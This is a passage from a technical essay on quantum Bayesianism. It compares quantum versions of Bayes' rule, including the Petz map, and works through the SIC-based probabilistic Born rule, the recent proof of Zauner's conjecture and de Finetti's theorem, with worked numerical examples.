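| Total | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 |

An agent who sees output 1 keeps only that column and divides each entry by the column's total. Her probability that the input was 1 rises from 1/4 to 0.225/0.30, or 3/4.

Nobody can fill in such a table for a qubit on a noisy line. The line is now a quantum *channel*, a physically allowed map from input states to output states. The agent has a density operator for the input qubit, and she can use the channel to calculate one for the output qubit. But an ordinary joint state describes two systems that exist at the same time, and the input is gone by the time the output arrives. Measuring the input qubit doesn't help, because that changes what the line receives. Proposals for a quantum Bayes' rule differ largely in what they put in place of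 the table. *Connecting Quantum Tomography and Quantum Retrodiction* (2026) notes that several of them disagree with each other and that none has the universal status of the classical rule.

### Conditional states

The table above could equally describe two bits in different cities, since classical probability uses the same formalism for two systems at one time and one system at two times. Quantum theory normally uses a joint density operator for two systems at one time, but a state and a channel for one system at two times. Leifer and Spekkens set out to treat both cases alike. They assign a set of quantum levels to a *region*, a small stretch of space and time in which an agent could intervene once, rather than to a system. A qubit on a noisy line occupies region A before the noise and region B after it.

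A *conditional state* of B given A, written C(B given A) here, is an operator on the two regions together. Classical conditional probabilities for B sum to 1 for every value of A. Correspondingly, taking the trace over B alone, which is the quantum form of summing a table over one variable, must turn C(B given A) into the identity on A. Leifer and Spekkens then copy the classical rules:

- The joint state is √ρ_A C(B given A) √ρ_A, in place of P(B given A) × P(A). Putting half of the factor on each side keeps a positive operator positive.
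- The state of B is the trace over A of C(B given A) ρ_A, in place of the law of total probability.
- To get C(A given B), multiply C(B given A) by √ρ_A on both sides and then by 1/√ρ_B on both sides, in place of Bayes' rule.

Two examples with the same prior show how similar the two kinds of case are. The first is the pair of qubits from the previous section, in the state (√3/2)(up, up) + (1/2)(down, down), and the second is a single qubit with weights 3/4 and 1/4 that passes from A to B unchanged. Both joint operators have 0.75 for (up, up) and 0.25 for (down, down) on the diagonal. The operator for the pair also has an off-diagonal entry of 0.433 linking (up, up) with (down, down), whereas in the operator for the single qubit the same number links (up, down) with (down, up). Transposing A's part of either operator gives the other, and in general this converts one kind of case into the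 other.

The single qubit's operator has an eigenvalue of −0.433, so it is not a density operator. It would assign a negative probability to the singlet outcome of a joint measurement on both regions. Nobody can carry out that measurement on one qubit at two different times, and Leifer and Spekkens accept such operators as joint states.

Their formalism is economical because its law of total probability covers the Born rule, the averaging of states over a random preparation, the action of a channel, and the change of state caused by a measurement before its result is known. A single Bayes' theorem likewise covers every kind of inversion. Applied to a measurement, it yields Fuchs's refined states, and applied to a channel, it yields a reverse channel that Barnum and Emanuel Knill had proposed for correcting errors.

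Leifer and Spekkens also list where the analogy fails. Their product depends on the order and grouping of its factors, so an equation between conditional states may stop being true when both sides are conditioned on a further variable. Joint states across time work for only two regions, and do not extend to three successive times or to two separated systems one of which also has a later stage. Even for a single pair of regions, the rules of inference are the same whether or not one region influences the other, but the allowed joint states differ. Any classical table can describe either arrangement.

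### The Petz map

The reverse channel of Leifer and Spekkens has an older source. Dénes Petz defined it in the 1980s for infinite as well as finite systems, apparently without connecting it to Bayes' rule, according to Karmakar and Parzygnat (2026), in *Bayesian inference and retrodiction for faithful states on von Neumann algebras*. Write π for the agent's prior state, Φ for the channel, and σ = Φ(π) for the output she predicts. The *Petz map* takes a state X of the output to

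R(X) = √π Φ†(σ^(−1/2) X σ^(−1/2)) √π.

Φ†, the adjoint of the channel, turns a measurement operator for the output into the operator that has the same probability when applied to the input. The formula therefore divides by the probability of the evidence, applies the likelihood and multiplies by the prior, as Bayes' rule does.

To check it on the noisy bit, let up stand for 0 and down for 1. Then π has 0.75 and 0.25 on its diagonal, σ has 0.70 and 0.30, and an output of 1 is the matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 1 in the position for down.

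1. Dividing by σ turns that entry into 1/0.30 = 3.33.
2. The adjoint of a line that flips one time in ten gives 0.33 for up and 3 for down.
3. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.25 for up and 0.75 for down, so the probability that a 1 went in is 3/4.

For a case where the matrices do not commute, let the noise act on phases. One time in ten it reverses the sign of the amplitude for down, which turns plus into minus and leaves up and down alone. Somebody then measures X at the far end and finds plus. An X reading is now wrong one time in ten, as the bit was. The noise leaves π unchanged, so σ = π. Refining σ on the result plus gives the state ψ, as in the previous section, and this is what the agent should believe about the qubit as it left the line. The Petz map takes her back to the other end:

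1. Dividing ψ's density operator by √σ on both sides gives a matrix whose entries are all 1.
2. The adjoint multiplies the off-diagonal entries by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.
3. Multiplying by √π on both sides gives rows (0.75, 0.346) and (0.346, 0.25).

For the qubit that entered the line, her probability of up stays at 0.75 and her probability of plus rises from 0.5 to 0.846, compared with 0.933 without the noise. She gets the same matrix if she treats the noise and the X measurement as a single imperfect measurement of the input and refines π in one step.

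The refinement is needed because the state plus describes the qubit after the X measurement, not the qubit that came out of the line. Feeding plus straight into the Petz map gives a matrix with rows (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5), so her probability of up would wrongly fall to 0.5.

### Changing beliefs as little as possible

Classical Bayesians can also derive Bayes' rule by looking for a new joint table that fits what an agent has learned about the output and otherwise differs as little as possible from the old one. This table is the old one with each column rescaled, which keeps the proportions within the column. If she is sure that the output was 1, this gives 3/4 again. If a smudged display leaves her only 90% sure, it gives 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.036 = 0.679, which agrees with Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. Many ways of measuring the difference between two tables lead to the same new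 table.

Bai, Buscemi and Scarani (2024), in *Quantum Bayes' rule and Petz transpose map from the minimum change principle*, extend the idea to channels. In place of the table, they take an entangled pair in which one partner has the prior state and send that partner through the channel. The resulting two-part state represents the forward process. They represent each candidate reverse channel in the same way, starting from a *reference state* τ for the output. Then they look for the reverse channel that makes the two representations closest, as measured by fidelity, which is 1 for identical states and 0 for states that a measurement can tell apart with certainty. The only constraint is that the reverse map must be a channel.

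If the forward representation and τ have no zero eigenvalues, exactly one reverse channel is best. When τ commutes with the predicted output σ, this channel is the Petz map, which does not depend on τ, just as the classical answer does not depend on the news. The two states commute if they are equal, in which case the fidelity reaches 1. They also commute if either is maximally mixed, or if the channel is a measurement and the news is classical information about its results.

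Otherwise the best channel depends on τ, and one has to decide what τ means. If τ is a fixed expectation that only guides the search, the reverse channel is still an ordinary linear map, but if τ is the evidence itself, the updated state is no longer a linear function of the evidence. In the phase noise example, as the evidence τ approaches the plus state, with a vanishing amount of extra noise to satisfy the theorem, the formula of Bai and colleagues gives a state with rows (0.75, 0.346) and (0.346, 0.25). This matches the two-step calculation, whereas the Petz map applied to plus gave the wrong answer. The nonlinear rule is therefore correct here, but the agent needs a different reverse channel for each piece of evidence.

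The choice of fidelity also matters. Liu and Wilde (2026), in *Unifying quantum measurement constructions via a relative-entropy minimum change principle*, replace fidelity with quantum relative entropy, the counterpart of the most common classical measure of divergence. Their forward processes prepare one of several states at random, and their reverse processes are measurements used to identify which state was prepared. They prove that one measurement is best for each reference state τ and give a formula for it. In the classical case the result is Bayes' rule for every τ, but in the quantum case different reference states give different measurements.

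Suppose a coin toss decides between a noisy up, with 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal, and an equally noisy plus. With τ set to the average of the two states, the relative-entropy rule gives what physicists call the *pretty good measurement*, which names the right preparation with probability 0.694. With a maximally mixed τ it gives a measurement that is right with probability 0.684. The fidelity rule gives the pretty good measurement both times. (Neither measurement is the best for guessing, since another one succeeds with probability 0.783. Leifer and Spekkens, who get the pretty good measurement by inverting the preparations, compare it to drawing a guess at random from the posterior, not to picking the likeliest answer.)

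The principle of minimum change therefore gives one classical rule but a family of quantum rules. The exception is ordinary updating on a measurement result, where *Quantum measurement retrodiction and entropic uncertainty relations* (2025) derives Fuchs's refined state from the principle. A broad class of divergences selects the same state.

### When an exact inverse exists

One can also insist on the equation behind Bayes' rule and ask when quantum theory allows it. In the noisy-bit table, the cell for input 1 and output 1 is both 0.25 × 0.9 and 0.30 × 0.75. Parzygnat and Russo (2020), in *A non-commutative Bayes' theorem*, require the same of operators. A *Bayesian inverse* is a physically allowed map G, taking input operators to output operators, such that

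Tr(σ G(A) B) = Tr(π A Φ†(B))

for every operator A on the input and B on the output.

Some linear map always satisfies this equation wherever σ is not zero, but that map need not be a possible process. If σ has no zero eigenvalues, the map is a possible process exactly when it takes Hermitian matrices to Hermitian matrices, so that real quantities stay real. Parzygnat and Russo show that this condition also guarantees the positivity a channel needs. If σ has zero eigenvalues, the equation fixes only part of the map, and that part must also be small enough for the rest to be filled in without losing positivity. Several inverses may then exist, which differ only on evidence to which the agent gave probability zero.

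The phase noise is its own exact inverse for the prior π. The flipping noise has an exact inverse for this prior when it acts on a classical bit, but not when it acts on qubits, which may be in superpositions. A measurement has an exact inverse only if all its operators commute with the prior, so the noisy X measurement has none. For the reading plus, the equation requires a "state" with rows (0.75, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.25). This would give the positive result along the Y axis a probability of 0.5 − 0.2i, a complex number that an agent cannot use as betting odds.

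When an exact inverse exists for a prior and a prediction without zero eigenvalues, it is the Petz map. Karmakar and Parzygnat show this agreement for a class of channels that respect a symmetry determined by the prior. The Petz map can thus be seen as extending the exact inverse to channels that have none, although it does not satisfy the exact inverse's equation for those channels.

### Adding logarithms

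Before most of this work, Warmuth and Kuzmin (2010) built a full calculus on a different product in *Bayesian generalized probability calculus for density matrices*. They wanted to use density matrices as priors in machine learning. The ordinary product of two positive matrices may not be positive or even symmetric, so they add the logarithms of the matrices and take the exponential of the sum. To get the posterior, they combine the prior with a likelihood matrix in this way and divide the result by its trace. They derive this rule by trading off relative entropy from the prior against the expected log-likelihood, which is also a way to derive the classical rule.

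The new product gives the same result whatever the order or grouping of an agent's evidence. Suppose she starts with no opinion about a qubit, then gets a Z reading of up and an X reading of plus from detectors that are each wrong one time in ten. If she uses the detectors' operators as likelihoods, her final probability of up is 0.823 in either order. Repeated refinement gives 0.90 if the Z evidence comes first and 0.74 if it comes last.

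But the product fails as a rule for measurement results. With the earlier prior of weights 3/4 and 1/4, a single noisy X reading lowers the agent's probability of up from 0.75 to 0.688, whether the reading is plus or minus. She knows this before she looks, so a bookie can sell her a ticket on up at 75 cents and buy it back at 68.8 cents after the reading, and she loses about 6 cents either way. Warmuth and Kuzmin do not offer the rule for this purpose. They say they have no quantum physical interpretation of it, and that the change of state on measurement does not appear explicitly in their calculus.

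### Reason or convenience

The table compares the rules on one problem, the noisy X reading of plus with prior weights of 3/4 and 1/4. It includes a "rotated" version of the Petz map, explained below.

| Rule | Up | Plus | Classical property kept | Classical property lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petz map, conditional states | 0.750 | 0.846 | The prior is the average of the possible posteriors | Evidence counts the same in any order |
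| Rotated Petz map | 0.750 | 0.658 | The prior is the average of the possible posteriors | Reversing an inference twice restores it |
| Minimum change, by fidelity | 0.750 | 0.846 | The update is the smallest that fits the news | One reverse process serves for all evidence |
| Exact Bayesian inverse | none | none | Both ways of factoring the joint distribution agree | An inverse always exists |
| Warmuth and Kuzmin | 0.688 | 0.877 | Evidence counts the same in any order | The prior is the average of the possible posteriors |

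Surace, Li and Buscemi (2026), in *Inevitability of the Petz transpose map*, make the strongest case that the choice is not arbitrary. They look for a single recipe that assigns a reverse channel to every prior and channel, and that always takes the predicted output back to the prior. They add four requirements:

- The reverse of two processes in a row is the reverse of the second followed by the reverse of the first.
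- Two independent processes can be reversed separately.
- The reverse of a unitary operation, which loses no information, is its ordinary inverse.
- Reversing a process twice gives back the original process.

Bayes' rule has all these properties, and earlier work had shown that the Petz map does too. In August 2026, Karmakar and Parzygnat still listed as an open question whether it was the only recipe that does. Two months later, Surace and colleagues proved that it is, for systems with finitely many levels. The square roots in the formula follow from the theorem, without having to be added by analogy.

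The proof by Surace and colleagues starts with a random choice between two channels that give the same predicted output from the same prior. They build this choice as a circuit, reverse it piece by piece, and show that its reverse is the same random choice between the two reverse channels. If the prior and the predicted output are both maximally mixed, this result and the first three requirements fix the reverse channel, because every unitary operation leaves a maximally mixed state unchanged. They then extend the result to other priors and predictions by compressing larger, maximally mixed systems. The only remaining freedom is that the recipe may add rotations, one that leaves the prior unchanged and one that leaves the predicted output unchanged.

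The fourth requirement removes these rotations. Without it, a family of rotated Petz maps remains, and if the recipe must also vary smoothly with the prior, a single number t specifies each map in the family. For the noisy X reading, t = 1 turns the agent's answer by 63 degrees about the Z axis, which lowers her probability of plus from 0.846 to 0.658 and leaves her probability of up at 0.75. Surace and colleagues distinguish the fourth requirement, which imposes a symmetry between the two directions of inference, from the other three, which express how processes fit together in a circuit.

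A bookie cannot exploit an agent who prefers t = 1. Her possible posteriors still average to her prior, so he cannot guarantee a profit by trading with her before and after the reading, though he could with a user of the logarithmic rule. Nor can he settle a bet on what a measurement of the input would have shown, because the qubit has already gone down the line. He might try to settle it by measuring an entangled partner, whose state changes by exactly the unrotated refinement if the pair was in the state (√3/2)(up, up) + (1/2)(down, down). But a pair with a different phase between the two terms gives each qubit the same prior, and the partner's state then changes by a rotated refinement, so the experiment tests the state of the pair and not the rule for retrodiction.

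Betting arguments exclude complex prices and rules whose posteriors do not average to the prior. Chaining, independence and unitary inversion are reasonable requirements for a single method that covers all problems, and they leave only the Petz map and its rotations. Choosing t = 0 is a convention, but a natural one, because it preserves a symmetry that classical inference has automatically. Bai and colleagues give up the single method by letting the reverse channel depend on the evidence, which breaks no rule of coherence. The classical rule has no such alternatives because the joint table already determines the posterior.

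## Can the Born rule be written with probabilities alone?

The rules in the previous two sections revise density operators. QBists find this an awkward way to state a theory of belief, because they hold that ρ only summarises an agent's betting prices. They want a Born rule that relates the prices directly, without amplitudes, operators or traces. A rule of this kind has already appeared for a qubit, where the probabilities of "up" along Z, "plus" along X and "plus" along Y determine the probability for every other direction. QBists use a single measurement in place of these three.

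### One measurement that fixes the state

A *reference measurement* is a single measurement whose outcome probabilities determine the state. The trace Tr(ρE) in the Born rule behaves like an inner product, with the matrices ρ and E as the vectors. A vector's inner products with every member of a basis determine the vector. A d-by-d Hermitian matrix has d² independent real parameters, so a reference measurement needs at least d² outcomes. A sharp measurement has at most d, but suitable generalised measurements exist for every d.

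The most symmetric of them is the SIC, short for "symmetric informationally complete". Its d² operators are Rᵢ = σᵢ/d, where each σᵢ is the projection onto a state vector, and Tr(σᵢσₖ) has the same value c for every pair of different projections. The requirement that the operators sum to the identity determines c. Multiplying that sum by σₖ and taking the trace gives

1 = (1/d) × [1 + (d² − 1)c],

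so c = 1/(d + 1).

For a qubit, this means four projections with c = 1/3 whose directions are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, as in the four-outcome measurement of the first section. Corner 1 is straight up and corner 2 leans towards plus. The probability of each outcome is (1 + cos θ)/4, where θ is the angle between the corner and the direction of the state. For ψ, whose direction is 60 degrees from up, this gives the four probabilities from the first section, about 0.375, 0.4125, 0.106 and 0.106.

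### The rule and the classical sum

Write p(i) for the agent's probability of SIC outcome i. Her density operator is then

ρ = Σᵢ [(d + 1)p(i) − 1/d] σᵢ.

To check this, note that the weights in square brackets sum to (d + 1) − d = 1. Call the weight for outcome k aₖ. The formula gives that outcome the probability

Tr(ρRₖ) = (1/d) × [aₖ + (1 − aₖ)/(d + 1)],

and inserting aₖ = (d + 1)p(k) − 1/d turns the right-hand side into p(k). No other matrix gives the same d² probabilities, because the SIC operators form a basis.

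Now take any other measurement, with outcomes j and operators Eⱼ. Let r(j|i) be the probability of outcome j for a system in the state σᵢ, which is where the Lüders rule leaves the system after SIC outcome i. Multiplying the formula for ρ by Eⱼ and taking the trace gives the probability q(j) of outcome j when nobody performs the SIC:

q(j) = Σᵢ [(d + 1)p(i) − 1/d] r(j|i).

QBists call this the *Urgleichung*, German for "fundamental equation". Every symbol in it except d is a probability. The law of total probability uses the same ingredients, but gives Σᵢ p(i) r(j|i). For ψ and the outcome Z up, the two calculations are:

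| SIC outcome | p(i) | Weight, 3p(i) − 1/2 | Z up, given i | Classical term | Quantum term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner 1 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Corner 2 | 0.4125 | 0.737 | 1/3 | 0.1375 | 0.246 |
| Corner 3 | 0.106 | −0.181 | 1/3 | 0.035 | −0.060 |
| Corner 4 | 0.106 | −0.181 | 1/3 | 0.035 | −0.060 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 0.583 | 0.750 |

The quantum total agrees with the Born rule. As in the two-slit case, the classical total is also correct, but for a different experiment, one in which somebody performs the SIC on the qubit before measuring Z. In *QBism, Polishing Some Points*, Fuchs and Blake Stacey therefore present the equation as an addition to probability theory that negates none of its rules.

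They also conclude that an unperformed SIC has no preexisting result. If it had one, and r(j|i) applied to it, the two totals would have to agree. This argument rules out only hidden variables that are themselves SIC results. A single qubit does have hidden-variable models, whose variables can take far more than four values.

A small rearrangement makes the equation easier to read. Let s(j) be the classical sum, and let u(j) be its value when all d² SIC outcomes are equally likely. Then

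q(j) − u(j) = (d + 1) × [s(j) − u(j)].

For Z up, u is 0.5 and s is 0.083 above it, so q is three times as far above u, or 0.25. For X plus, s is 0.644, and tripling its excess of 0.144 over u gives a q of 0.933. Performing the SIC first therefore shrinks the difference between the agent's probability and its value under complete ignorance to 1/(d + 1) of its original size, and the rule restores the full difference.

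### Which prices the rule allows

An agent who obeys only the classical axioms may assign the four corners any non-negative probabilities that sum to 1. For many of these assignments, the rule gives probabilities below 0 or above 1. If she is certain of corner 1, the weights are 2.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and Z up gets a probability of 2. No quantum state gives a SIC outcome a probability above 1/d, which is one half for a qubit. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 are within this limit, but the rule still gives a probability of −0.02 for the direction opposite the midpoint of corners 1 and 2.

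A list of four probabilities corresponds to a qubit state exactly when their squares add up to at most 1/3. The sum is 1/3 for pure states, such as ψ, and smaller for all others. In the last example the squares add up to 0.34, so that list doesn't correspond to any state.

In systems with more than two levels, the squares of the probabilities for a pure state still add up to 2/(d(d + 1)), but this condition is no longer enough to identify the pure states. In a three-level system, the lists of probabilities that satisfy it form a seven-dimensional surface, and the pure states fill only a four-dimensional part of that surface. Identifying them requires a further equation with products of three probabilities. Its coefficients are the real parts of Tr(σᵢσⱼσₖ), which are usually calculated from the complex vectors behind the SIC. The rule itself no longer contains amplitudes, but they still determine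 the constants that restrict which probabilities an agent may use in it.

Probabilities can replace the operators for measurements, just as they replace the states. The d² numbers r(j|i) are inner products of Eⱼ with the members of a basis, so they determine Eⱼ. A measuring device is therefore equivalent to a table of conditional probabilities, and so is a physical process that loses no information. For example, a device might turn up into down and down into up before somebody performs the SIC. Corner 1 then clicks with probability 0 if the qubit starts in the state of corner 1, and with probability 1/3 if it starts in the state of any other corner. With these numbers as r, the rule gives corner 1 a probability of 0.375/3 = 0.125, compared with 0.375 without the device.

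This translation does not settle whether a system's evolution or the table of an agent's conditional probabilities is more fundamental. Fuchs and Stacey use it to argue that if the evolution is such a table, it is as personal as the agent's state, and nobody can build a many-worlds picture on it. The algebra does not establish this, because an Everettian can regard the evolution as a physical fact, calculate the same table from it and use the same equation.

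### Do SICs exist in every dimension?

This form of the rule needs a SIC for every number of levels d. Gerhard Zauner conjectured in 1999 that one always exists, and for over 25 years nobody could prove it. Counting parameters and equations makes the conjecture look unlikely. A list of d² pure states has d²(2d − 2) free parameters, and requiring equal overlaps imposes (d⁴ − d²)/2 equations. For three levels there are 36 of each. For ten levels there are 1,800 parameters and 4,950 equations.

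Zauner also proposed generating the d² vectors from a single starting vector by applying combinations of two operations. The first moves every entry down a place, with the last entry going to the top. The second multiplies the entries in turn by 1, ω, ω² and so on, where ω is a complex number whose d-th power is 1. For a qubit, these operations are the matrices X and Z. The task is to find a starting vector for which any two of the resulting vectors have a squared overlap of 1/(d + 1).

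For three levels, the vector (0, 1, −1)/√2 works. Shifting its entries cyclically gives (−1, 0, 1)/√2, whose overlap with the original is −1/2, and the square of that is 1/4. Multiplying the original entries by successive powers of ω gives an overlap of (ω + ω²)/2, which is also −1/2. Fuchs and Stacey report that by late 2025 researchers had found SICs for every d from 2 to 196 and for some larger values, up to 45,372.

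In 2025 Marcus Appleby, Steven Flammia and Gene Kopp gave a construction of SICs for every d above 3 that depends on two unproved conjectures. They first use a special function to build a *ghost SIC*, a set of d² matrices that satisfy the equations for a SIC but are not Hermitian, so they do not describe a measurement. They then replace one square root with its negative throughout to obtain a SIC.

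Such an exchange keeps every polynomial equation between the numbers true, but it can turn real numbers into imaginary ones. For example, in one SIC for a seven-level system, the square of the starting vector's first entry is (3√2 − 2)/28, which is positive. Replacing √2 with −√2 makes the square negative, so the entry becomes imaginary. Under certain conditions, an exchange can also turn a ghost into a set of Hermitian matrices that form a true SIC.

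The construction depended on two conditions from number theory. The first was an equation called the *twisted convolution identity*, which ensures that the ghost matrices are projections. The second was that the values of the special function are algebraic numbers (roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients) and change in the predicted way under the exchange. Harold Stark's conjectures from the 1970s imply the second condition.

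Two papers closed both gaps on 30 September 2026. In *Real Quadratic Fields and Finite Quantum Dilogarithms I*, Radchenko and Wheeler (2026) showed that the special values satisfy a large system of polynomial equations, which implies that the values are algebraic. They also deduced the missing identity, writing out the argument for the main case. In *The Twisted Convolution Identity and Ghost r-SICs from Finite Quantum Dilogarithms*, Appleby, Flammia and Kopp (2026) extended the proof to all the cases their construction uses. This proved unconditionally that ghost SICs exist, but Appleby, Flammia and Kopp noted that nobody had yet shown how the values behave under the exchange.

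*Stark Units for Real Quadratic Fields and Reciprocity Laws*, a manuscript dated 4 October 2026, supplied this last step. Large language models generated nearly all of its arguments, which two mathematicians then checked and edited. They had heard a few days earlier from Imran Zaidi, an independent researcher who had used language models to prove part of the result, including Zauner's conjecture for many even dimensions. Van Loo and Oggier (2026) confirm in *Real Fiducial Vectors Only Exist in Dimensions d ≡ 3 (mod 4)* that the three pieces together prove Zauner's conjecture, which means that SICs exist in every finite dimension.

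Most of the literature predates this result and treats existence as an assumption. Even in November, *Communication inequalities* (2026) described the question as open and restated it in terms of a communication task. Suppose a sender encodes one of d² messages in a single d-level system, and a receiver measures the system to guess the message. A SIC exists exactly when they can make the receiver right with probability 1/d and every possible mistake equally likely. With a qubit and four messages, the receiver is right half the time and makes each of the three mistakes one time in six.

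Before the proof, a sceptic of QBism could object that the simple form of the equation might fail for systems with some number of levels, in which case the rule could hardly express a universal norm. The proof removes that objection for systems with finitely many levels. A particle's position needs infinitely many levels, and the formula has no direct meaning there because 1/d would be zero. Fuchs and Stacey call the restriction to finite systems inessential, though they have wondered whether quantum theory itself should be finite.

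The proof matters less to the philosophy. As Fuchs and Stacey acknowledge, any reference measurement with d² independent operators allows a Born rule in terms of probabilities, though with a messier formula, and the existence of such measurements was never in doubt. A proof that SICs exist also doesn't explain why an agent should use the equation. Its main ingredients, the special values and their exchanges, belong to a problem about number fields that David Hilbert posed in 1900, and nobody has shown that they are connected to betting.

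### Is the rule an extra kind of coherence?

Matthew Weiss's dissertation, *Redesigning quantum theory*, describes quantum mechanics as probability theory with additional "nonclassical coherence conditions". Suppose an agent has the four SIC probabilities for ψ but thinks Z up has a probability of only 0.60. She can restore the equation in several ways:

- raise her probability for Z up to 0.75
- keep 0.60 and lower her probability for corner 1 from 0.375 to 0.30, adjusting the other corners
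- keep both and decide that the Z detector misreports three times in ten, which changes her r(up|i) from 1 and 1/3 to 0.70 and 0.433

When an agent's probabilities violate the equation, it does not determine which of them to change. Similarly, the sum rule does not determine which price to change when an agent's prices for Ash, Birch and "Ash or Birch" are inconsistent.

Unlike clashing prices on horses, the price of 0.60 for Z up does not expose her to a sure loss. Fuchs and Stacey concede that the inconsistency "is not of a purely logical kind". They see it as a conflict between her wish to do well in the world and the character the world happens to have. The rule is thus a norm like the archer's "allow for the wind", and its authority depends on facts that no argument about rationality can establish. "Addition to coherence" is a fair name only if the reader remembers that the rule, unlike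 coherence, depends on such facts.

The form of the equation has a better justification than its numbers. Suppose an agent assumes that her p(i) and r(j|i), which describe the experiment with the reference measurement, settle what she should expect without it. A coin toss between two preparations averages both p and q, so q has to depend on p linearly. If outcome j lumps two finer outcomes together, their r's and their q's both add, which makes q linear in r as well. If she also treats all n reference outcomes alike, only one type of formula remains:

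q(j) = Σᵢ [αp(i) − β] r(j|i).

Probabilities must sum to 1, so β = (α − 1)/n. One number, α, is still free. Applying the formula to the reference measurement itself, which must return p, fixes α. Let m be the probability that an immediate repetition of the reference measurement gives the same result, with all other results equally likely. Then

α = (n − 1)/(nm − 1).

If repeating the measurement always gives the same result, m and α are both 1 and the formula is the law of total probability. For a SIC, n is d² and m is 1/d, so α is d + 1 and β is 1/d.

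None of this is specific to quantum theory. For example, a machine might read a hidden coin, get it wrong one time in four, and then turn the coin to match its reading. Here n is 2 and m is 0.75, so α is 2 and β is 1/2. If the agent expects the machine to read heads with probability 0.7, the formula gives heads a probability of 2 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.9 when the machine stays switched off. This is correct, because the machine would read heads with probability 0.7 if the coin showed heads nine times in ten. Weiss proves that rules of this form exist throughout *generalised probabilistic theories*, which drop the classical sample space but keep ordinary probabilities for each experiment. He adds that the form can apply even where a classical explanation is available.

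The coin's weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and they can never be negative, because the machine always leaves the coin in one of its two definite states and every coin is a mixture of these. By contrast, a SIC leaves a qubit in one of four pure states. ψ is pure but is not one of these four, and a pure state is never a mixture of others, so at least one of its weights must be negative. The same argument applies to any reference measurement with finitely many outcomes. Weiss goes further and interprets Bell inequalities as limits on how close a rule for the observed correlations can come to the law of total probability.

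The derivation above assumes that p and r determine q, which is a large assumption that an agent is free to doubt. It requires her to give two outcomes the same probability whenever their r's agree, however different the devices that produce them. This is the strong form of noncontextuality behind the version of Gleason's theorem for generalised measurements. The SIC form of the rule still relies on this assumption, so anyone who thought it needed a defence will still think so.

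### What the dimension does

The only symbol in the equation that is not a probability is d. It sets the number of reference outcomes and, through m = 1/d, the size of the correction. The number of outcomes alone does not determine the correction. A four-sided die that somebody simply looks at has n = 4, as the qubit does. But looking at the die again always shows the same face, so its α is 1, while the qubit's is 3. To use the rule, an agent must therefore judge that she has a two-level system and that her device is a SIC for it.

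The status of this judgement is awkward for QBists, who treat states, devices and evolutions as personal beliefs. They take the standard that relates an agent's beliefs to be objective, and d is part of that standard. Two agents can disagree about every probability in the equation and still use the same rule, but if they disagree about d, they are using different rules. A natural conclusion is that d is a physical feature of the system. A QBist who rejects this has to explain how an objective standard can contain a number that is a matter of opinion.

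The equation achieves little without further conditions, as an example in Tokuo's *QBism Logic* (2026) shows. The paper builds a formal language for an agent's commitments and their revision, in which d is a fixed parameter and the definitions do not presuppose quantum theory. In the example, the agent may hold any list of d² reference probabilities, including certainty about one outcome, and every other measurement gives all its outcomes equal probability, whatever she believes. The equation holds because the weights always sum to 1, and no negative probability appears. The example is artificial, since its measurements reveal nothing. But the same equation also describes a qubit, so the physics must lie in which lists and measurements are allowed.

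Weiss accepts this and focuses on the allowed lists. He replaces the SIC with a reference measurement built from a *3-design*, a finite set of states that approximates the full set of pure states more closely than a SIC does. A simple example for a qubit has six outcomes. The agent rolls a die to choose between Z, X and Y, then performs the chosen measurement. If somebody immediately repeats the whole procedure, the same result recurs with probability 1/3, the opposite result never occurs, and each of the other four has probability 1/6. The rule looks much as before, with weights of 3p(i) − 1/3. Weiss proves that for any such reference measurement, the table of repetition probabilities determines the complete set of allowed lists. In this version, an agent can therefore state all of finite-dimensional quantum theory in terms of probabilities, without separate triple products.

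This comes closer to an explanation than the SIC equation does, but the table itself still needs explaining. Weiss tries to derive it by starting with an unspecified table and adding restrictions until only quantum theory is left. The decisive restriction concerns the payoffs an agent attaches to a measurement's outcomes and the equivalent payoffs she can find for the reference outcomes. For a certain class of measurements, Weiss requires the two sets of payoffs to have the same average square, average cube and so on, when the reference payoffs are multiplied using a special nonclassical rule. The requirement is mathematically natural, because the nonclassical product is as close to ordinary multiplication as the theory permits. But the agent can violate it without facing a sure loss, so it is hard to see why she should care about it, and Weiss himself says that the motivation for his assumptions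 remains unsettled.

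## If quantum states are beliefs, how can agents discover one and agree on it?

The Born rule relates an agent's prices to one another but does not set them, and laboratories seem to need more than that. To calibrate a source of qubits by *state tomography*, a team runs the source thousands of times, measures Z on some of the qubits, X on others and Y on the rest, and reports the density operator that best fits the frequencies. On the usual description, the source prepares the same unknown state every time, so the team seems to be discovering a fact when it finds out which state it is.

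If a state is somebody's belief, an "unknown state" is a contradiction in terms, as Caves, Fuchs and Schack (2001) concede in *Unknown Quantum States*. Sometimes another person holds the belief, as in quantum cryptography, where the sender knows which state she sent. But no one knows the state a laser emits, so Caves, Fuchs and Schack set out to describe tomography without the phrase "unknown state". De Finetti faced the same problem in the 1930s with the "unknown probability" of a coin.

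### De Finetti's theorem

Someone who takes probabilities to be degrees of belief cannot say that a bent coin has an unknown probability of heads. She can say that the order of the tosses makes no difference to her. De Finetti called her beliefs *exchangeable* if they meet two conditions:

- Her probability for a sequence of results depends only on how many heads it contains.
- She could extend her beliefs to any larger number of tosses without breaking the first condition.

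He proved that her probability for a particular sequence with n heads in N tosses is then a weighted average of pⁿ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁿ over the values of p from 0 to 1, and that her probabilities determine the weights uniquely. She therefore bets as if the coin had a fixed chance p of heads and the weights were her opinion about p.

Caves and colleagues repeat a short proof by David Heath and William Sudderth:

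1. Imagine a much longer run of M tosses, of which m are heads.
2. Every arrangement of the m heads is equally likely. The first N tosses are therefore like N draws, without replacement, from an urn of M balls with m marked "heads".
3. As M grows, removing a few balls hardly changes the urn, so the draws become independent, each with a chance m/M of heads. Her weights are her probabilities for the value of m/M in the long run.

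The second condition rules out some symmetric beliefs. Suppose she is sure that two tosses will differ but has no idea which will be heads. Her beliefs are symmetric, but she cannot extend them symmetrically to a third toss, because at least two of any three tosses must match.

### Learning about a source

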